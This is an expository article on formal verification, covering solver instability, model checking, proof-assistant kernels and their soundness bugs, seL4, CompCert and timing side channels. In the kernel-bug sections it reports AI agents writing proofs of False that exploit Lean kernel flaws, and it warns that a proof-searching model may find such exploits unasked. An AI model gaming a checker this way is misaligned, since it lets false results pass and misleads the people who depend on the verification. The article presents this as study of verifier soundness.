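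It is less clear whether instability is permanent. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability*, Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues suspect that many cases come from fixable engineering faults in the solvers. They have since found one in Z3. The same term can often arise through a short chain of instances or a longer one, and the depth Z3 recorded for the term depended on which chain it explored first. If it explored the longer chain first, the next instance could exceed the depth limit and the proof would fail.

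Z3 has corrected this since version 5.0. Cebeci and colleagues tested the correction on 55 troublesome queries from the Mariposa study, each in 100 versions. The number of queries for which Z3 proved some versions and answered "unknown" to others fell from 27 to 4. Timeouts, which are a large part of the problem, fell only from 1,813 to 1,779 out of 5,500 runs.

A proof can also stop passing when the prover is updated, even if the code hasn't changed. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes some memory-copying routines that Quentin Ochem, chief product officer of AdaCore, which develops SPARK tools, had proved in SPARK seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover used different heuristics and could not complete some of the steps. Ochem knew how to repair the proof by running the prover, seeing which checks failed, allowing more time, and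 adding intermediate assertions where needed. He estimated that this would take several days and kept putting it off.

In 2026 he gave the job to a coding agent, along with the original blog post about the proof and a few general hints. It finished in about an hour. He then asked it to make the proof easier for the prover, and it reduced the time limit for each check from 600 seconds to 120. Most of the time was spent running the prover, not the language model. This is a single case reported by a company with a product to sell, and it was unusually favourable because the code already contained a specification and much of the reasoning. But this kind of repair suits an agent well, since the prover identifies the exact checks that fail.

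### Bounded model checking

A bounded model checker takes a program with assertions in it and examines every run up to a certain length. CBMC does this for C and Kani for Rust. Instead of asking for a loop invariant, the tool replaces the loop with a fixed number of copies of its body. With three copies, the array-maximum routine becomes:

```
m := a[0]
if 1 < n and a[1] > m then m := a[1]
if 2 < n and a[2] > m then m := a[2]
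if 3 < n and a[3] > m then m := a[3]
```

The tool gives each successive value of m its own name, which turns the program into one large formula. A solver then looks for an input that makes an assertion fail. The formula represents machine integers bit by bit, so the solver can also find faults such as the midpoint overflow. If the solver finds a failing input, the programmer can usually reproduce the failure by running the program on that input.

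The three copies cover all arrays of one to four elements. There are 2¹²⁸ arrays of four 32-bit elements alone, far more than anyone could test. But the check does not cover longer arrays, so a faulty routine that skips the fifth element (position 4) would pass and then give the wrong answer on [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

To keep users from mistaking such a pass for a full proof, the tool can add an assertion, after the last copy of the loop body, that the loop has finished. If arrays may have any length, this assertion fails. If the loop always goes through a block of 16 bytes, 16 copies are enough for the assertion to hold, and the result then applies to every run. Users can also get a pass by assuming that n is at most 4, but the result then holds only for those values of n.

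The solver's work grows with the number of copies. Two nested loops of 100 passes each need 10,000 copies of the inner body, and the solver may run out of time. Bounded model checkers are also affected by solver instability. In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) shuffled the facts in queries from ESBMC, another bounded model checker. Z3 was unstable on 8% of 100 randomly chosen queries and on 29% of 100 hard queries, on which Z3 or cvc5 had already timed out. The figures for cvc5 were 6% and 9%.

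These rates are not directly comparable with those of the Mariposa study, because Evans and colleagues used a different threshold. Where all variants of a query finished, they called it unstable if the standard deviation of the solving times was at least as large as the mean. They also think a tool could save a lot of time by arranging its queries well, because some queries in the study took nearly 16 minutes in their original order and almost no time in another.

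### Exploring every state of a design

Some faults are present in a design before anyone writes the code. Distributed systems are especially prone to such faults because messages and failures can occur in so many orders. Leslie Lamport's language TLA+ lets engineers describe a design as a set of starting states and a set of allowed steps. A model checker called TLC then follows every allowed step from every starting state and checks each new state it reaches. This is called explicit-state model checking because the tool visits and stores the states one by one.

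Suppose several threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, share some data that only one of them may use at once. Each thread is in one of three locations: outside, ready or inside. A one-bit lock is 0 when the data is free and 1 when it is in use. In a faulty design, a thread moves from outside to ready if the lock is 0, and in a later step it sets the lock to 1 and goes inside. With two threads, A and B, the checker finds this run:

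| Step | A | B | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | outside | outside | 0 |
| A finds the lock free | ready | outside | 0 |
| B finds the lock free | ready | ready | 0 |
| A sets the lock and enters | inside | ready | 1 |
| B sets the lock and enters | inside | inside | 1 |

In the correct design, a thread tests and sets the lock in a single step as it goes from ready to inside. The checker then finds no state with both threads inside.

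Two threads with three locations each and a one-bit lock have at most 3² × 2 = 18 states. For ten threads the limit is 3¹⁰ × 2 = 118,098, which a computer can still check easily, but each further thread triples it. Engineers call this growth state explosion. The number of states the system can reach is often much smaller. In the correct design it is 8 for two threads and 6,144 for ten, but it also more than doubles with each new thread. Engineers therefore check small versions of a design and hope that any fault would show up there, although a pass for ten threads does not prove that the design works for eleven.

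TLC can also check liveness properties in a finite model by looking for endless runs that loop through the same states. Even the correct lock allows such a run, in which A enters and leaves forever while B stays ready. The property that every ready thread eventually enters therefore fails, unless the engineer assumes that a thread with infinitely many chances to enter will eventually take one.

The best-known industrial user of TLA+ is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) describes its first years of using TLA+, starting in 2011. In the design of DynamoDB, a database service, the checker found a fault that could lose data after a particular sequence of failures and recoveries. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the fault, and the shortest run that showed it was 35 steps long. According to the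 abstract of the TLA+ Conference's *TLA+ at AWS* talk, people at Amazon have created more than 100 TLA+ models.

TLA+ also had benefits besides finding faults. Brooker (2024), in slides about TLA+ at AWS, quotes a 2020 paper on an AWS database. The database team used TLA+ to make sure they understood their protocols, to check them with TLC, and to document them. They thought the precise documentation was perhaps the most useful of the three.

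TLC checks the model, and the code may differ from it. If a programmer implements the correct lock with one instruction to test it and another to set it, the fault returns in the code even though the model is still correct. *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) reports that AWS engineers now also use P, a language for describing systems as state machines. They test the running software too, for instance by causing failures on purpose or by checking general properties on many generated inputs. Such tests cover far fewer cases than TLC does, but they can catch mistakes that exist only in the code.

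### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation simulates a program on approximate values, each of which stands for many real ones. Interval analysis, the simplest version, keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each variable. If x lies between 0 and 10, then x + 5 lies between 5 and 15. As long as each interval contains every value that can occur, a result without warnings applies to all runs.

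A loop may run millions of times, so the tool cannot follow every pass. For example, a loop might start with i = 0 and add 1 as long as i < 100. At the loop test, i is first 0, then between 0 and 1, then between 0 and 2. Because the upper bound keeps growing, the tool replaces it with infinity, a step called widening. It then goes through the loop again. The body runs only if i < 100, so i is at most 99 before the addition and at most 100 after it. The tool thus finds the invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ 100 automatically.

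The drawback is false alarms. The earlier warning about dividing by x − x + 1 arises because interval analysis ignores that both x's are the same number. In the array-maximum loop, intervals cannot express that i is less than n when n is unknown, so the tool would also warn about reading a[i]. More refined analyses also track bounds on sums and differences of two variables, such as i − n ≤ −1, which is enough to remove that warning, but they need more time and memory.

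Patrick Cousot's group at the École normale supérieure in Paris developed Astrée, an analyser of this kind, for safety-critical C programs. In 2003 Astrée proved, with no false alarms, that the Airbus A340's primary flight control software, about 132,000 lines of C, was free of run-time errors such as division by zero, overflow and access outside an array. The group then extended Astrée for the Airbus A380's software.

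This kind of software suited the method, since it used no recursion and did not request new memory while running. The group also added special approximations for calculations that are common in flight control, such as digital filters. The proof rules out the listed errors in every run, but the specification doesn't cover how the aircraft should fly, so a program that moved the rudder the wrong way could still pass.

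## Proof assistants and the small checker that must be trusted

Anyone who relies on an SMT solver such as Z3 has to trust hundreds of thousands of lines of code. A proof assistant does the final check in a far smaller program called the kernel. The search for a proof can use any method, because the kernel rechecks the result.

### Statements as types

In most programming languages, a type describes a kind of data. The number 3 has the type Nat in Lean (the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on), and a compiler rejects a program that supplies text where a number should go. Lean and Rocq also use types to represent logical statements. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a type, and a proof of it is a term, or expression, of that type. The term rfl (short for "reflexivity") proves an equation whenever both sides compute to the same value, so it proves this one. The statement 2 + 2 = 5 is also a type, but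 it has no terms.

A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "P(n) holds for every n" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). The kernel checks a proof by checking that a term has a certain type, much as compilers do for ordinary programs.

The type called False should have no terms. Any statement follows from a proof of False, so anyone who can get a kernel to accept one can get it to accept a proof of any statement. People who find a flaw in a kernel usually demonstrate it by using it to prove False.

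### A proof by induction

Lean defines addition by two rules, n + 0 = n and n + (k + 1) = (n + k) + 1. This makes n + 0 = n true by definition, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction, which shows that the equation holds for 0 and that if it holds for k, it also holds for k + 1.

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => exact congrArg Nat.succ ih
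```

The first line gives the statement. After "by" come tactics, which are commands that build the proof. The induction tactic splits the goal into two cases:

- For 0, the goal is 0 + 0 = 0. Both sides compute to 0, so rfl proves it.
- For k + 1, the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1, and the hypothesis ih is 0 + k = k. By the second rule, the left side of the goal is (0 + k) + 1, so adding 1 to both sides of ih gives the goal. Nat.succ is the function that adds 1, and congrArg applies it to both sides.

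The kernel never sees the tactics. Lean runs them to produce a single term, which looks like this apart from some details:

```
fun n => Nat.rec (motive := fun m => 0 + m = m)
  rfl
  (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
  n
```

This is a function from a number n to a proof about n. The "motive" is the property to prove, and Nat.rec is the induction principle, or recursor. Nat.rec takes a proof for 0 and a function that turns a proof for k into one for k + 1. For n = 2, it starts with rfl and applies that function twice. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that users declare a type and its constructors (here zero and succ), and Lean derives the recursor from these, together with rules for computing with it.

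Recursion needs limits, because otherwise a function that calls itself forever could pass as a proof of False. Lean's kernel allows recursion only through recursors. Rocq's kernel accepts recursive functions directly, so it needs a guard checker to confirm that each recursive call receives a smaller argument.

### Any program may propose a proof

This division of labour goes back to LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) describes how LCF users could write their own code to construct proofs without risking correctness. Only a small set of functions, one for each rule of the logic, could create a theorem, so all other code had to call them to create one. Isabelle still works this way. Lean and Rocq produce a complete proof term for the kernel to check, so a different program can check it again later.

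A tactic can therefore be complicated, or even wrong, and the worst it can do by itself is fail or produce a term that the kernel rejects. Lean's grind tactic, for example, borrows many of its methods from SMT solvers but has to produce an ordinary proof term. According to Lean's slides, Leonardo de Moura, who created Z3, started Lean in 2013 to combine the two styles of proving because small edits to code kept breaking solver proofs.

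A language model can also write the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude spent 11 days, working mostly on its own, on a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The proof is 13 million lines long, over five times the size of Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Nobody has to read all of it to find out whether the theorem follows from the axioms.

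Someone has to read the theorem's statement, because the kernel checks only that the proof proves the statement. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, uses the term faithfulness for whether the statement says what was intended, and treats this as a separate problem from finding the proof. Suppose a program subtracts a withdrawal from an account balance, and the theorem is that the result is never below zero. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so 3 − 5 is 0 and the theorem is true even when the withdrawal exceeds the balance. Proving it therefore doesn't show that the program prevents overdrafts. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic used a tool called comparator to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib.

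The axioms need checking too. Lean has three standard axioms, and Anthropic's proof uses only those, but any file can add more, including false ones. The command "#print axioms" lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Unfinished proofs also show up in this list, because Lean treats its marker for a missing step as an axiom.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this list matters. While using GPT-5.6 for code review, the security company found a bug in a low-level function for cutting up strings, and it used the bug to get Lean to mark a tiny, meaningless proof of the theorem as checked. The false proof used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer without having the kernel repeat the calculation. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms shows that the proof relied on native evaluation.

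### Proof-carrying code

*Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), by the computer scientist George Necula, applies the same principle to programs from strangers. A computer receives machine code from an untrusted producer and wants to know, before running it, that the code is safe. It works like this:

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy, which states what the code may do and what it may assume when it starts.
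2. The producer writes the code, computes the verification condition that the policy requires, proves it, and sends the code and proof together. If the code has loops, the producer also sends their invariants.
3. The consumer computes the verification condition again from the code it has received. It does not rely on a formula from the producer, who might have sent an easier one.
4. The consumer checks that the proof establishes this formula. Necula represented proofs as terms, so this is a type check.
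5. If the check succeeds, the consumer runs the code, with no need for safety checks while it runs.

Suppose the code reads eight bytes starting at position 8 of a network packet, and the policy guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes. The consumer's formula then includes this condition:

```
length ≥ 64  ⇒  8 + 8 ≤ length
```

If an attacker changes the code to start reading at position 100, the condition becomes 100 + 8 ≤ length. This does not follow from the policy, so no proof can establish it. An attacker could still change the code and leave the proof valid, but the changed code would then also satisfy the policy.

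Necula and Peter Lee tested the idea on packet filters, small programs that an operating system runs on incoming network packets to decide which ones an application should receive. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996) describes the full experiment, which the 1997 paper summarises. Necula and Lee wrote four filters in hand-optimised assembly language for the DEC Alpha processor. The policy let a filter read only the packet and a small scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards, so that it could not loop. Each filter's proof was checked once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran faster than equivalents that used the Berkeley Packet Filter (which interprets filters instruction by instruction), software fault isolation (which inserts checks into the machine code) or the safe programming language Modula-3.

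Producing the proofs was the hard part, but the policy was simple enough for a tool to generate them automatically. Because the policy covers only memory and termination, a filter that selects the wrong packets would still pass.

### How kernels have failed

A kernel is a program and can have bugs. Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, a list that the developers keep, records about 50 fixed critical bugs since version 8.0 and six that were still open in the edition for version 8.20. Nineteen of the fixed bugs were in the code that compares and evaluates terms, much of which is there for speed, rather than in the core rules of the logic. One bug could make this code confuse constructors if a type had more than 256 of them. Another made the translation of names into the programming language OCaml ambiguous, so True and False could become the same thing.

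Most of the people listed as finding bugs work on Coq. Enrico Tassi found one bug by running coqchk, Coq's separate checker, on a large mathematics library. The developers considered some bugs very unlikely to occur by chance, but noted that users could run into others by mistake.

More bugs have been found recently. Rocq (2025) lists a repair to the guard checker among the highlights of version 9.1. OSV's *CVE-2026-72703*, a vulnerability database entry, describes another guard-checker bug, introduced in Coq 8.20 and fixed in Rocq 9.2.0. When several functions called each other, the checker could wrongly treat a parameter as unchanging, because it checked only each function's calls to itself. A user could then define a number equal to its own successor, and so prove False, while Rocq's list of assumptions showed nothing unusual.

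A bug report from Red Hat describes a different kind of failure. Rocq sorts types into levels, called universes, to rule out paradoxes like that of the set of all sets. A user can turn off the check on these levels within a module, and it should turn back on when the module ends. In the affected versions, the check stayed off even though Rocq displayed it as on. A later proof of False again appeared free of assumptions.

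AI systems helped find several of the Lean kernel bugs that came to light in the summer of 2026. Patrick Hulin found one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's notes of 22 July 2026. Exploiting it required a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel. Lean files can contain such programs, which can already interfere with the kernel in cruder ways, so the recommended way to check proofs from untrusted authors is with comparator, which this bug did not affect.

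Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it with no extra axioms. The developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traced the error to nested inductive types, types declared with the help of other types. To process one, the kernel builds a temporary type. If a parameter did not occur in any constructor, it disappeared from the temporary type, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers proposed a fix within an hour. According to Lean's notes of 28 July 2026, this bug could get past comparator as well.

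Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to report one of the flaws described in Lean's notes of 21 August 2026. The kernel remembered which terms it had found equal and combined these results, so the result of one check could depend on which checks came before. An OpenAI agent then wrote two separate proofs of False that exploited this. Another flaw was in Lean's runtime system, outside the logic. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt memory, which an attacker could use to produce a proof of False. The trusted base therefore includes the runtime system as well as the kernel.

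Most of these bugs need a deliberately constructed input to trigger them, so they do not suggest that ordinary Lean proofs are wrong. But a model that searches for anything the kernel will accept may find such inputs even if nobody asks it to. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, quotes de Moura's reaction to the false Collatz proof: "This is going to keep happening." De Moura added that AIs are very good at exploiting such bugs.

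### Independent checkers and verified kernels

One remedy is to have several kernels written by different people. Lean's include nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which is written in Lean. The false Collatz proof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, but it relied on a different bug in each, and the nanoda developers had already fixed theirs. Brossard concluded that an independent check had not been enough, while the Lean developers concluded that independent checking still works if users keep both checkers up to date.

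The evidence from August on independent checkers is mixed. Nanoda rejected both of the OpenAI agent's proofs but accepted another false proof, which exploited an error in how the kernel recognises logical statements. The developers believe that lean4lean does not have that error, but lean4lean did have the nested-type bug, because its author had copied that part of the design from the main kernel. Independent checkers help most when they do not share the main kernel's design.

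The Lean Kernel Arena tests such checkers on valid and invalid proofs. Its *sonanoda* page shows that an experimental variant of nanoda rejects all 49 invalid proofs and accepts 100 of the 102 valid ones. The two failures are a nuisance but not a soundness bug, which would mean accepting an invalid proof.

The other remedy is to verify the kernel itself. *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020), by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, presents a checker for most of Coq's logic and a proof, written in Coq, that the checker is correct. Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light, has a soundness proof that extends to its machine code. Neither project removes all need for trust. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, so such proofs must assume something extra about the logic. They can still rule out programming mistakes like those in Lean's kernel.

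Verifiers such as Dafny and Verus have no small checker of this kind, so users have to trust both the solver and the code that generates the verification conditions. Lean's slides call Dafny's trusted base "vast". After a bug is fixed, a Lean user can run the corrected kernel, or several kernels, on the same proof term, whereas a Dafny user has to repeat the proof search with the new version of the solver, which may fail because of proof instability.

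## From the proof to the running machine

A kernel can confirm that a theorem follows from its axioms, but the theorem concerns a mathematical description of a program, and what runs in the end is machine code on a physical processor. Several steps lie between the two, and each needs either a proof of its own or an assumption:

| Link | What has to hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to specification | The specification demands what people want | It leaves out a requirement |
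| Specification to source code | The specification allows everything the code can do | The proof covers a model that differs from the code |
| Source code to machine code | The compiler preserves the program's meaning | The compiler has a bug |
| Machine code to processor | The processor behaves like the model in the proof | The chip or the model is wrong |
| Program to surroundings | The operating system, network and devices behave as assumed | A network message arrives twice |

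### Refinement

A refinement proof shows that an abstract description of a system allows every behaviour of a more detailed one. For example, an abstract description might have a memory manager keep a set of free pages (blocks of memory) and hand out any one of them on request, while the real code keeps the free pages in a list and always hands out the first. The description allows many choices that the code never makes, which is acceptable because the proof only has to show that it allows everything the code does.

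To prove this, one first defines a relation R between abstract states and states of the code. Here R holds if the set contains exactly the pages on the list and no page is on the list twice. The starting states must satisfy R, and so must the states after every step:

```
if R(a, c) and the code can go from c to c′,
then the abstract system can go from a to some a′ with R(a′, c′)
```

With the list [4, 9, 2] and the set {2, 4, 9}, the code hands out page 4 and keeps [9, 2]. The abstract system can do the same and keep {2, 9}, so R still holds. By induction, every run of the code has a matching abstract run. The condition about duplicates is necessary because with the list [4, 9, 4] the code would eventually hand out page 4 twice, and the abstract system could not match that.

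If C refines B and B refines A, then C refines A, so engineers can prove a large refinement in several smaller steps. A safety property of A, such as "no two programs hold the same page", also holds for C. Secrecy may not carry over. For example, if the abstract description allows any choice of page, code that allocates an even-numbered page when a secret bit is 0 and an odd-numbered one when it is 1 still refines that description, but it reveals the bit.

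### seL4

seL4 is a microkernel, a small operating-system core that controls memory and communication and leaves most other work to ordinary programs. Its proof in Isabelle has several layers. The abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel does. Below it, an executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and below that is the C code. In the original version, for example, the abstract specification let the scheduler pick any thread that was ready to run, while the executable one picked by priority. The team later added proofs of security properties above these layers and, for some processors, a proof about the machine code below them.

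*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) reports about 165,000 lines of refinement proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. The total of 200,000 lines also includes frameworks, libraries and generated proofs. About two thirds of the refinement proof connects the two specifications, so most of it deals with the design rather than the details of C.

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and programming. The often-quoted 20 person-years covers the proof work. A team of ten does 20 person-years of work in two years, though press reports sometimes present these figures as calendar years. The group thinks it could repeat the project in less than 10 person-years, because much of the original effort went into research and new tools.

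The project took 25 person-years, or about 350 lines of C per person-year. The group cites a rule of thumb that conventional security certification at the second-highest level costs $1,000 per line, which would come to $8.7 million for seL4. The verified kernel was cheaper than that if a person-year cost less than about $350,000.

Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. Donaldson reports that when the team added a new mechanism for replying to messages, repairing the proofs took about a person-year. He also cites evidence that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement. The essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* applies the same growth rate to code size. Linux has about 4,000 times as many lines as seL4, so it would need 16 million times the effort. If seL4 took 8 person-years, which is optimistic, Linux would take 128 million.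 This estimate extrapolates from a single project and ignores any savings from dividing Linux into separate parts, but even a far slower growth rate would make proving Linux by hand infeasible.

Klein (2009) listed what the original proof took for granted: the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code, the management of caches and the hardware. The project's current list, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, is more detailed:

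- About 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly are correct, and about 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the model describes, and the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can access memory without going through the processor do not overwrite the kernel. A driver for such a device therefore needs verification too, even if it runs as an ordinary program.
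- The team has found all the conditions under which the kernel can safely use virtual memory itself. Isabelle checked that the kernel meets the conditions on the team's list, but not that the list is complete.
- For the proof that secrets do not leak, the model contains every channel through which information can flow. The team knows that this is false.

These assumptions identify what a reviewer still has to check, including roughly 1,500 lines that need reading by hand. They also apply only to particular versions of seL4. The project warns that some properties do not hold on every platform and configuration, and the multicore version has no proof.

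### Three ways across the compiler gap

A proof about C code gives little assurance about the running program if the compiler mistranslates the code. One remedy is to prove the compiler correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this with CompCert, a compiler for most of the C language, written and verified in Coq. Its main theorem states that if the source program has no undefined behaviour and CompCert produces machine code, then the source program allows all of the machine code's observable behaviour. The compiler works in a series of passes, each with its own refinement proof, and these proofs combine to prove the main theorem.

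According to Donaldson, the development had 42,000 lines of Coq. About 6,000 were the compiler, 4,000 defined the meaning of the languages involved, and 32,000 were proof. *Cyber Resilience* gives the effort as 6 person-years, while *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* gives about 3. The condition about undefined behaviour matters in practice. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that writes past the end of an array, because C assigns no meaning to such a program.

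Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested how much difference the proof makes. Their tool Csmith generates random C programs that have no undefined behaviour and print a checksum of their variables at the end. They compiled each program with several compilers and settings and compared the checksums. If any differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on at least one valid program and silently mistranslated at least one other.

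CompCert was among them, but its faults were in places that the proof did not cover. Six wrong translations came from the unverified front end, which reads the source text and works out the types. For example, it compared the two sides of −1 <= (1 && x) as unsigned numbers, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the result false when it should always be true. Another fault came from the model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore emit an invalid instruction, although the assembler caught it. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in the verified middle part after about six years of processor time, while the other compilers had many bugs in that part. Leroy later extended the proof to more of the front end.

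Another remedy, called translation validation, checks each translation the compiler makes instead of proving the compiler correct. If a compiler replaces x × 8 with a left shift of x by three bits, an SMT solver can confirm that the two agree for every 32-bit value. The seL4 project does this for the whole kernel on some architectures. A tool translates both the C code and the machine code into a common form, splits them into pieces without loops, and uses solvers to compare the pieces.

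This works with an ordinary optimising compiler, but the check has to run again for every build, and it may fail on a correct translation. The seL4 team also concedes that the solvers give less assurance than Isabelle. CompCert combines the two approaches. An unproved program decides which values to keep in which registers (the processor's own storage), and a proved checker confirms the choice is valid.

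Checkers of this kind can also have bugs. Donaldson's group tested commercial tools that chip designers use to compare a design written in a C-like language with the resulting circuit. The group's program, Equifuzz, generated complicated designs, each constructed so that it always behaved the same as a trivial one. When a tool wrongly reported a mismatch, its counterexample often showed the incorrect value it had computed for the design. The group could then use the tool to check the false claim that the design produced this value, and sometimes the tool proved it. The vendors have since confirmed and fixed the bugs.

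Engineers can also leave out the compiler and prove the machine code correct directly. AWS's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes such a proof for a routine that encrypts stored data. Engineers wrote the routine in Arm assembly language, and it handles five 16-byte blocks at a time. The proof is done in HOL Light, a proof assistant whose kernel has only a few hundred lines, and it applies a model of each instruction to the bytes of the machine code. It covers inputs of fewer than five blocks (six for decryption) case by case. For longer inputs, it uses loop invariants that track the registers, the memory and the values that make each block's encryption different.

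The official standard is written in prose, so the AWS team could not prove that its specification matched the standard. Instead, the team ran the specification on test cases before starting on the code. The proof now runs automatically whenever somebody changes the routine, and no change goes in unless the proof passes.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out another advantage of proofs about machine code. Programs in many languages compile to the same instructions, so one model of the processor can serve them all. But he still considers the trusted base huge. For an ordinary application, it includes that model and a model of how Linux runs a program.

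### Does the processor match its model?

A model of a processor can be wrong, so engineers test it against real chips. AWS runs random instructions on both and compares the results. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* describes a more thorough effort for Morello, an experimental Arm processor. Morello uses capabilities, which are pointers with hardware-enforced limits on the memory they can be used to access.

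Researchers at Cambridge, Edinburgh, Arm and SRI International produced a single definition of Morello's instructions that could be run as a program, used to generate tests, and translated into Isabelle. The tests found bugs in Arm's original specification, in implementations and in the researchers' own tools, though none of the bugs weakened the memory protection. The researchers then proved in Isabelle that, during normal execution, no program can gain access to more memory than its capabilities already allow. The proof covers the architecture, which is the set of rules that every such chip should follow, but a particular chip may still break those rules.

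### Bugs in and around verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These three systems run on several machines at once, and their developers had proved large parts of them correct. Fonseca and colleagues read the code and ran tests, and they found 16 bugs:

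- 11 were in the interface between the verified code and the operating system or network. In one case, the interface code assumed that a single read from a network connection returns a whole request, although the network may deliver it in pieces.
- 3 were in the specifications.
- 2 were in the verification tools, where a fault could invalidate the guarantee for the whole system.

The study found no bugs in the protocols, which are a common source of trouble in unverified distributed systems. So the proofs worked where they applied, and a tester looking for the remaining faults would do best to start at the boundaries of what was proved. But the study covers only three research systems, and its count excludes any bugs that reviews and tests missed.

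Several discoveries from 2026 concern the layers that proofs rest on. They can be sorted by the assumption that failed:

- The compiler preserves meaning. *FM-Agent* (2026) reports 339 bugs in a compiler called CCC, 111 of which caused incorrect code generation. If somebody proved a program correct and compiled it with CCC, the machine code might not have the proved property.
- The tools reject false claims. *Lie to Me* (2026) covers four toolchains for zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic files that show that a computation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The researchers fed the toolchains false values and found 13 bugs, seven of which affected soundness. The Lean and Rocq kernel bugs of the same year belong here too.
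- The processor follows its specification. *VSpector* (2026) compares two processors with 5,685 rules from the documents that define the RISC-V instruction set, and reports 73 bugs, 42 of them new. In six of the new ones, the processor accepted an instruction that it should have rejected.

None of these studies began with a verified program that then failed. They show how often the assumptions behind such a program are false, not how often false assumptions cause harm. In a more direct example, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further faults. But Wilson has a commercial interest in testing, and Inc. Russia's short account does not identify the assumption that failed.

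A Lean model can differ from the code it describes, just as a TLA+ model can. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case where Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had a Claude model describe a code library in Lean. This led to 16 proposed fixes for bugs in the library. A mismatch between the Lean version and the library does little harm when looking for bugs, because a programmer can confirm each bug in the real code. It matters much more when claiming that the library is correct.

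Axioms can hide a similar mismatch. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed a claim to have verified SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly. The reviewers found four explicit axioms in the Lean files. One of them is that a feature of the processor model is switched off. This may be reasonable, but somebody has to check that it is true of the real system.

### Timing and other side channels

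A program can give the right output every time and still leak a secret. Suppose a server checks a secret 16-byte code by comparing it with the user's guess, byte by byte, and stops at the first difference. It accepts the right code and no other, so it meets its specification. But a guess with a correct first byte takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the delay can find the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2¹²⁸.

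Cryptographers avoid this by writing constant-time code, in which secrets affect neither the branches the program takes nor the memory addresses it uses. A proof that code is constant-time shows that any two runs with the same public inputs take the same branches and use the same addresses, even if their secrets differ. AWS reports such proofs for all the assembly routines it had identified for its main cryptographic library by October 2025. For the newer AES-XTS routine, it has so far proved the constant-time property only for the parts that handle an incomplete final block.

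A proof that source code is constant-time may not hold for the machine code, because a compiler can turn branch-free source into machine code with a branch. CompCert's main theorem does not rule this out, since the behaviour it preserves does not include running time.

The hardware can also undermine a constant-time proof. In 2018 researchers published the Spectre attacks, which exploit the way processors guess the outcome of a branch and run ahead before checking the guess. If a program tests whether i is inside an array and then reads a[i], the processor may read past the end of the array while it waits for the test. It later discards the result, but the read leaves traces in the cache that an attacker can detect by timing later reads. A proof that the program never reads outside the array remains valid, because the usual model of a processor doesn't include the discarded read. seL4's proof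 of confidentiality has the same limit, since it covers the places where the kernel stores information but not timing.

### FlashProve: a paper, a protocol and a program

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a research prototype for checking which language model produced an answer. The provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, and anyone can check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the weights.

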